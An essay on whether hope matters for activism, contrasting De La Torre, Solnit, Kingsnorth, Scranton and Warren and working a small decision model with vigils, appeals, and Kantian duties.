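In his *Kellogg 2026 Lecture*, the theologian De La Torre (2026) objects to hope because of what it lets comfortable people ignore. He once took students to a squatter village in Mexico, where one said she had seen hope in a little girl's eyes. He answered that the girl would probably be poor all her life, and that the student wanted to see hope so that she would not have to do anything. He distinguishes hopelessness from despair. People who cross the desert from Mexico with two jugs of water are desperate, but they have not given up. He has worked on immigration for over twenty years and thinks the situation will get worse, but he fights because doing so defines his humanity.

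Solnit makes nearly the opposite claim, that despair is the luxury of people who are safe. In her climate essay, she recalls a Cambodian immigrant who told her that without hope she would not have struggled, and without struggling she would not have survived Pol Pot. De La Torre recalls gang members who read his manuscript in jail and understood the hopelessness at once. Each has chosen witnesses who agree with them, and comfortable people can probably use either attitude as an excuse. Solnit also says that people who persist without hope show "a kind of hope" by persisting. That makes her right by definition, and De La Torre could fairly object to being told what he feels. She is more convincing when she grants that many people resist on principle even when despair is realistic.

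Solnit and De La Torre disagree more seriously about small successes. Solnit admires the boat owners who rescued the people they could. De La Torre retells the story of a girl who throws stranded starfish back into the sea one at a time, and says he sides with the grumpy old man who tells her that she can't save them all. He fears that celebrating the one she saves makes it easier to forget the thousands she doesn't. But his own favourite tactics worked. In 1969 the Young Lords, a Puerto Rican group in New York, burned a wall of uncollected rubbish on Third Avenue, and he says the city now collects it twice a week. He presumably would not have told the story if the protest had failed.

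Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer, gave up environmental campaigning after two decades. He told Wen Stephenson, in Grist's *I withdraw*, that people hope only when they are powerless, and that much campaigning is dishonest because it has to pretend that politics can reverse the destruction of nature. He still favours "winnable battles", such as protecting wildlife. His reasons depend on results more than van der Lugt's do, since he left work he thought could not succeed and kept to work he thought could. Stephenson replied that even if nobody can stop global warming, cutting emissions would still spare many people suffering. Solnit would surely agree. This is a better answer to Kingsnorth than objecting to his mood, because it disputes his estimate of what campaigning can achieve. By 2017, according to Sierra Club's *Paul Kingsnorth Ditches False Hope for "Dark Ecology"*, Kingsnorth was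 saying that he had given up only false hope.

The American writer Roy Scranton sees uncertainty as a reason for pessimism. In *Impasse* (2025), he argues that climate change is too complex for people to understand or manage, and that belief in progress hides this from them. He recommends an "ethical pessimism" that accepts human limits. Solnit would say that an unknown future leaves room to act, while Scranton thinks people should not be confident in plans whose effects they cannot foresee. That is a good reason to prefer simple measures, such as moving homes away from a flood plain, to grand ones, but not a reason to do less.

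The philosopher Calvin Warren, in *Black Nihilism and the Politics of Hope*, makes the most radical objection. He argues that American politics depends on black suffering, so hoping for redress through politics keeps the violence going. The Constitution counted enslaved people as three-fifths of a person, and the amendments that followed the Civil War promised equality but did not deliver it. In his view, each new hope renews people's faith in the system that harms them.

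Solnit would point to abolition and the civil rights movement as proof that things change. Warren could answer that the violence only changed its form. But the end of legal slavery was an enormous gain for the four million people it freed, whatever came after. If no improvement could count as evidence against Warren's claim, historical evidence can't support it either. His warning is more convincing when applied to particular hopes. For example, a movement that puts all its effort into the next election may well be strengthening the people who disappoint it.

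### Choosing between a vigil and an appeal

Suppose the government is about to deport a family from a village, and their neighbour Ruth has three hours free. She could stand in a vigil outside the detention centre, which will not affect the decision, or help a lawyer prepare the family's appeal, which will raise their chance of staying by one percentage point. She would give 1,000 hours of her time to keep them in the village. She also thinks that standing by her neighbours is worth 8 hours to her, whatever comes of it. If s is this value, which does not depend on results, the decision rule becomes: act if

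(a − b) × value of the outcome + s > cost of acting.

The vigil is worth 0 + 8 − 3 = 5 hours, and the appeal is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 8 − 3 = 15 hours. Solidarity gives Ruth the same reason to do either, so her choice should depend on the likely results. A duty to help usually works this way, and a person who chose the vigil because results did not matter to her would be letting her neighbours down.

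If the family has asked to see friendly faces at the gate, the vigil may express solidarity much better than paperwork does. If s is 20 for the vigil and still 8 for the appeal, the vigil is the better choice, at 17 to 15. If the final appeal has already failed, the vigil is still worth 5 hours, while someone who counted only the decision would stay at home.

Not everyone will accept a single sum, because many philosophers think some acts are wrong however good their results, and no value of s can represent that. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who needs a job and is offered one in a laboratory that develops chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. Accepting would have better results, but Williams thought it mattered that George would be the one doing the work.

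| Situation | If only results count | If other reasons count too |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses between a vigil and an appeal that express equal solidarity | Help with the appeal | Help with the appeal |
| The family's last appeal has failed, and they will not see the vigil | Stay at home | Perhaps join the vigil |
| A lie about another family would probably win the appeal | Lie, if it does more good than harm | Do not lie |
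| George can slow down weapons research by joining it | Take the job | Perhaps refuse |

Reasons that do not depend on results are therefore strongest when they are reasons not to do something, or when nothing useful is left to do. They are little help in choosing among useful acts, which is the choice most campaigners face.

### When someone may stop

According to New Humanist, van der Lugt holds that effort toward a worthy goal is always worthwhile. That cannot be right as a rule for spending time, because no one has time for every worthy goal. If one campaign cannot succeed and another might, a person who continues with the first has to explain why she owes her time to it rather than to the people the second would help.

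Nora can easily justify giving up on her railway station. Once there are houses on the track, carrying on would leave her 15 hours worse off unless s made up the difference, and it is hard to see how duty or dignity would require that of her. For an opponent of slavery at a time when abolition seems hopeless, s is much larger. But his duty is to the enslaved people, so he may abandon his petition and hide fugitives instead.

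Kant distinguishes between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as not lying, leaves no choice about when to comply, while an imperfect duty, such as helping others, lets a person decide how and how much to help. Ruth may go home when she is tired, or take a year off, and other people can take her place at the gate. But she must not give the police false evidence against the family, however hopeless their case is.

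People who act only on principle also risk missing the signs that they should change course. Solnit complains of activism that aims more to show one's virtue than to get results. Van der Lugt thinks pessimists are better protected from this because they assess more honestly what is working. That may be true, but the assessment helps only if they are prepared to drop what isn't working. The writer who finds hope of little use could ask himself each year whether his lectures have helped anyone, and change them if they haven't.
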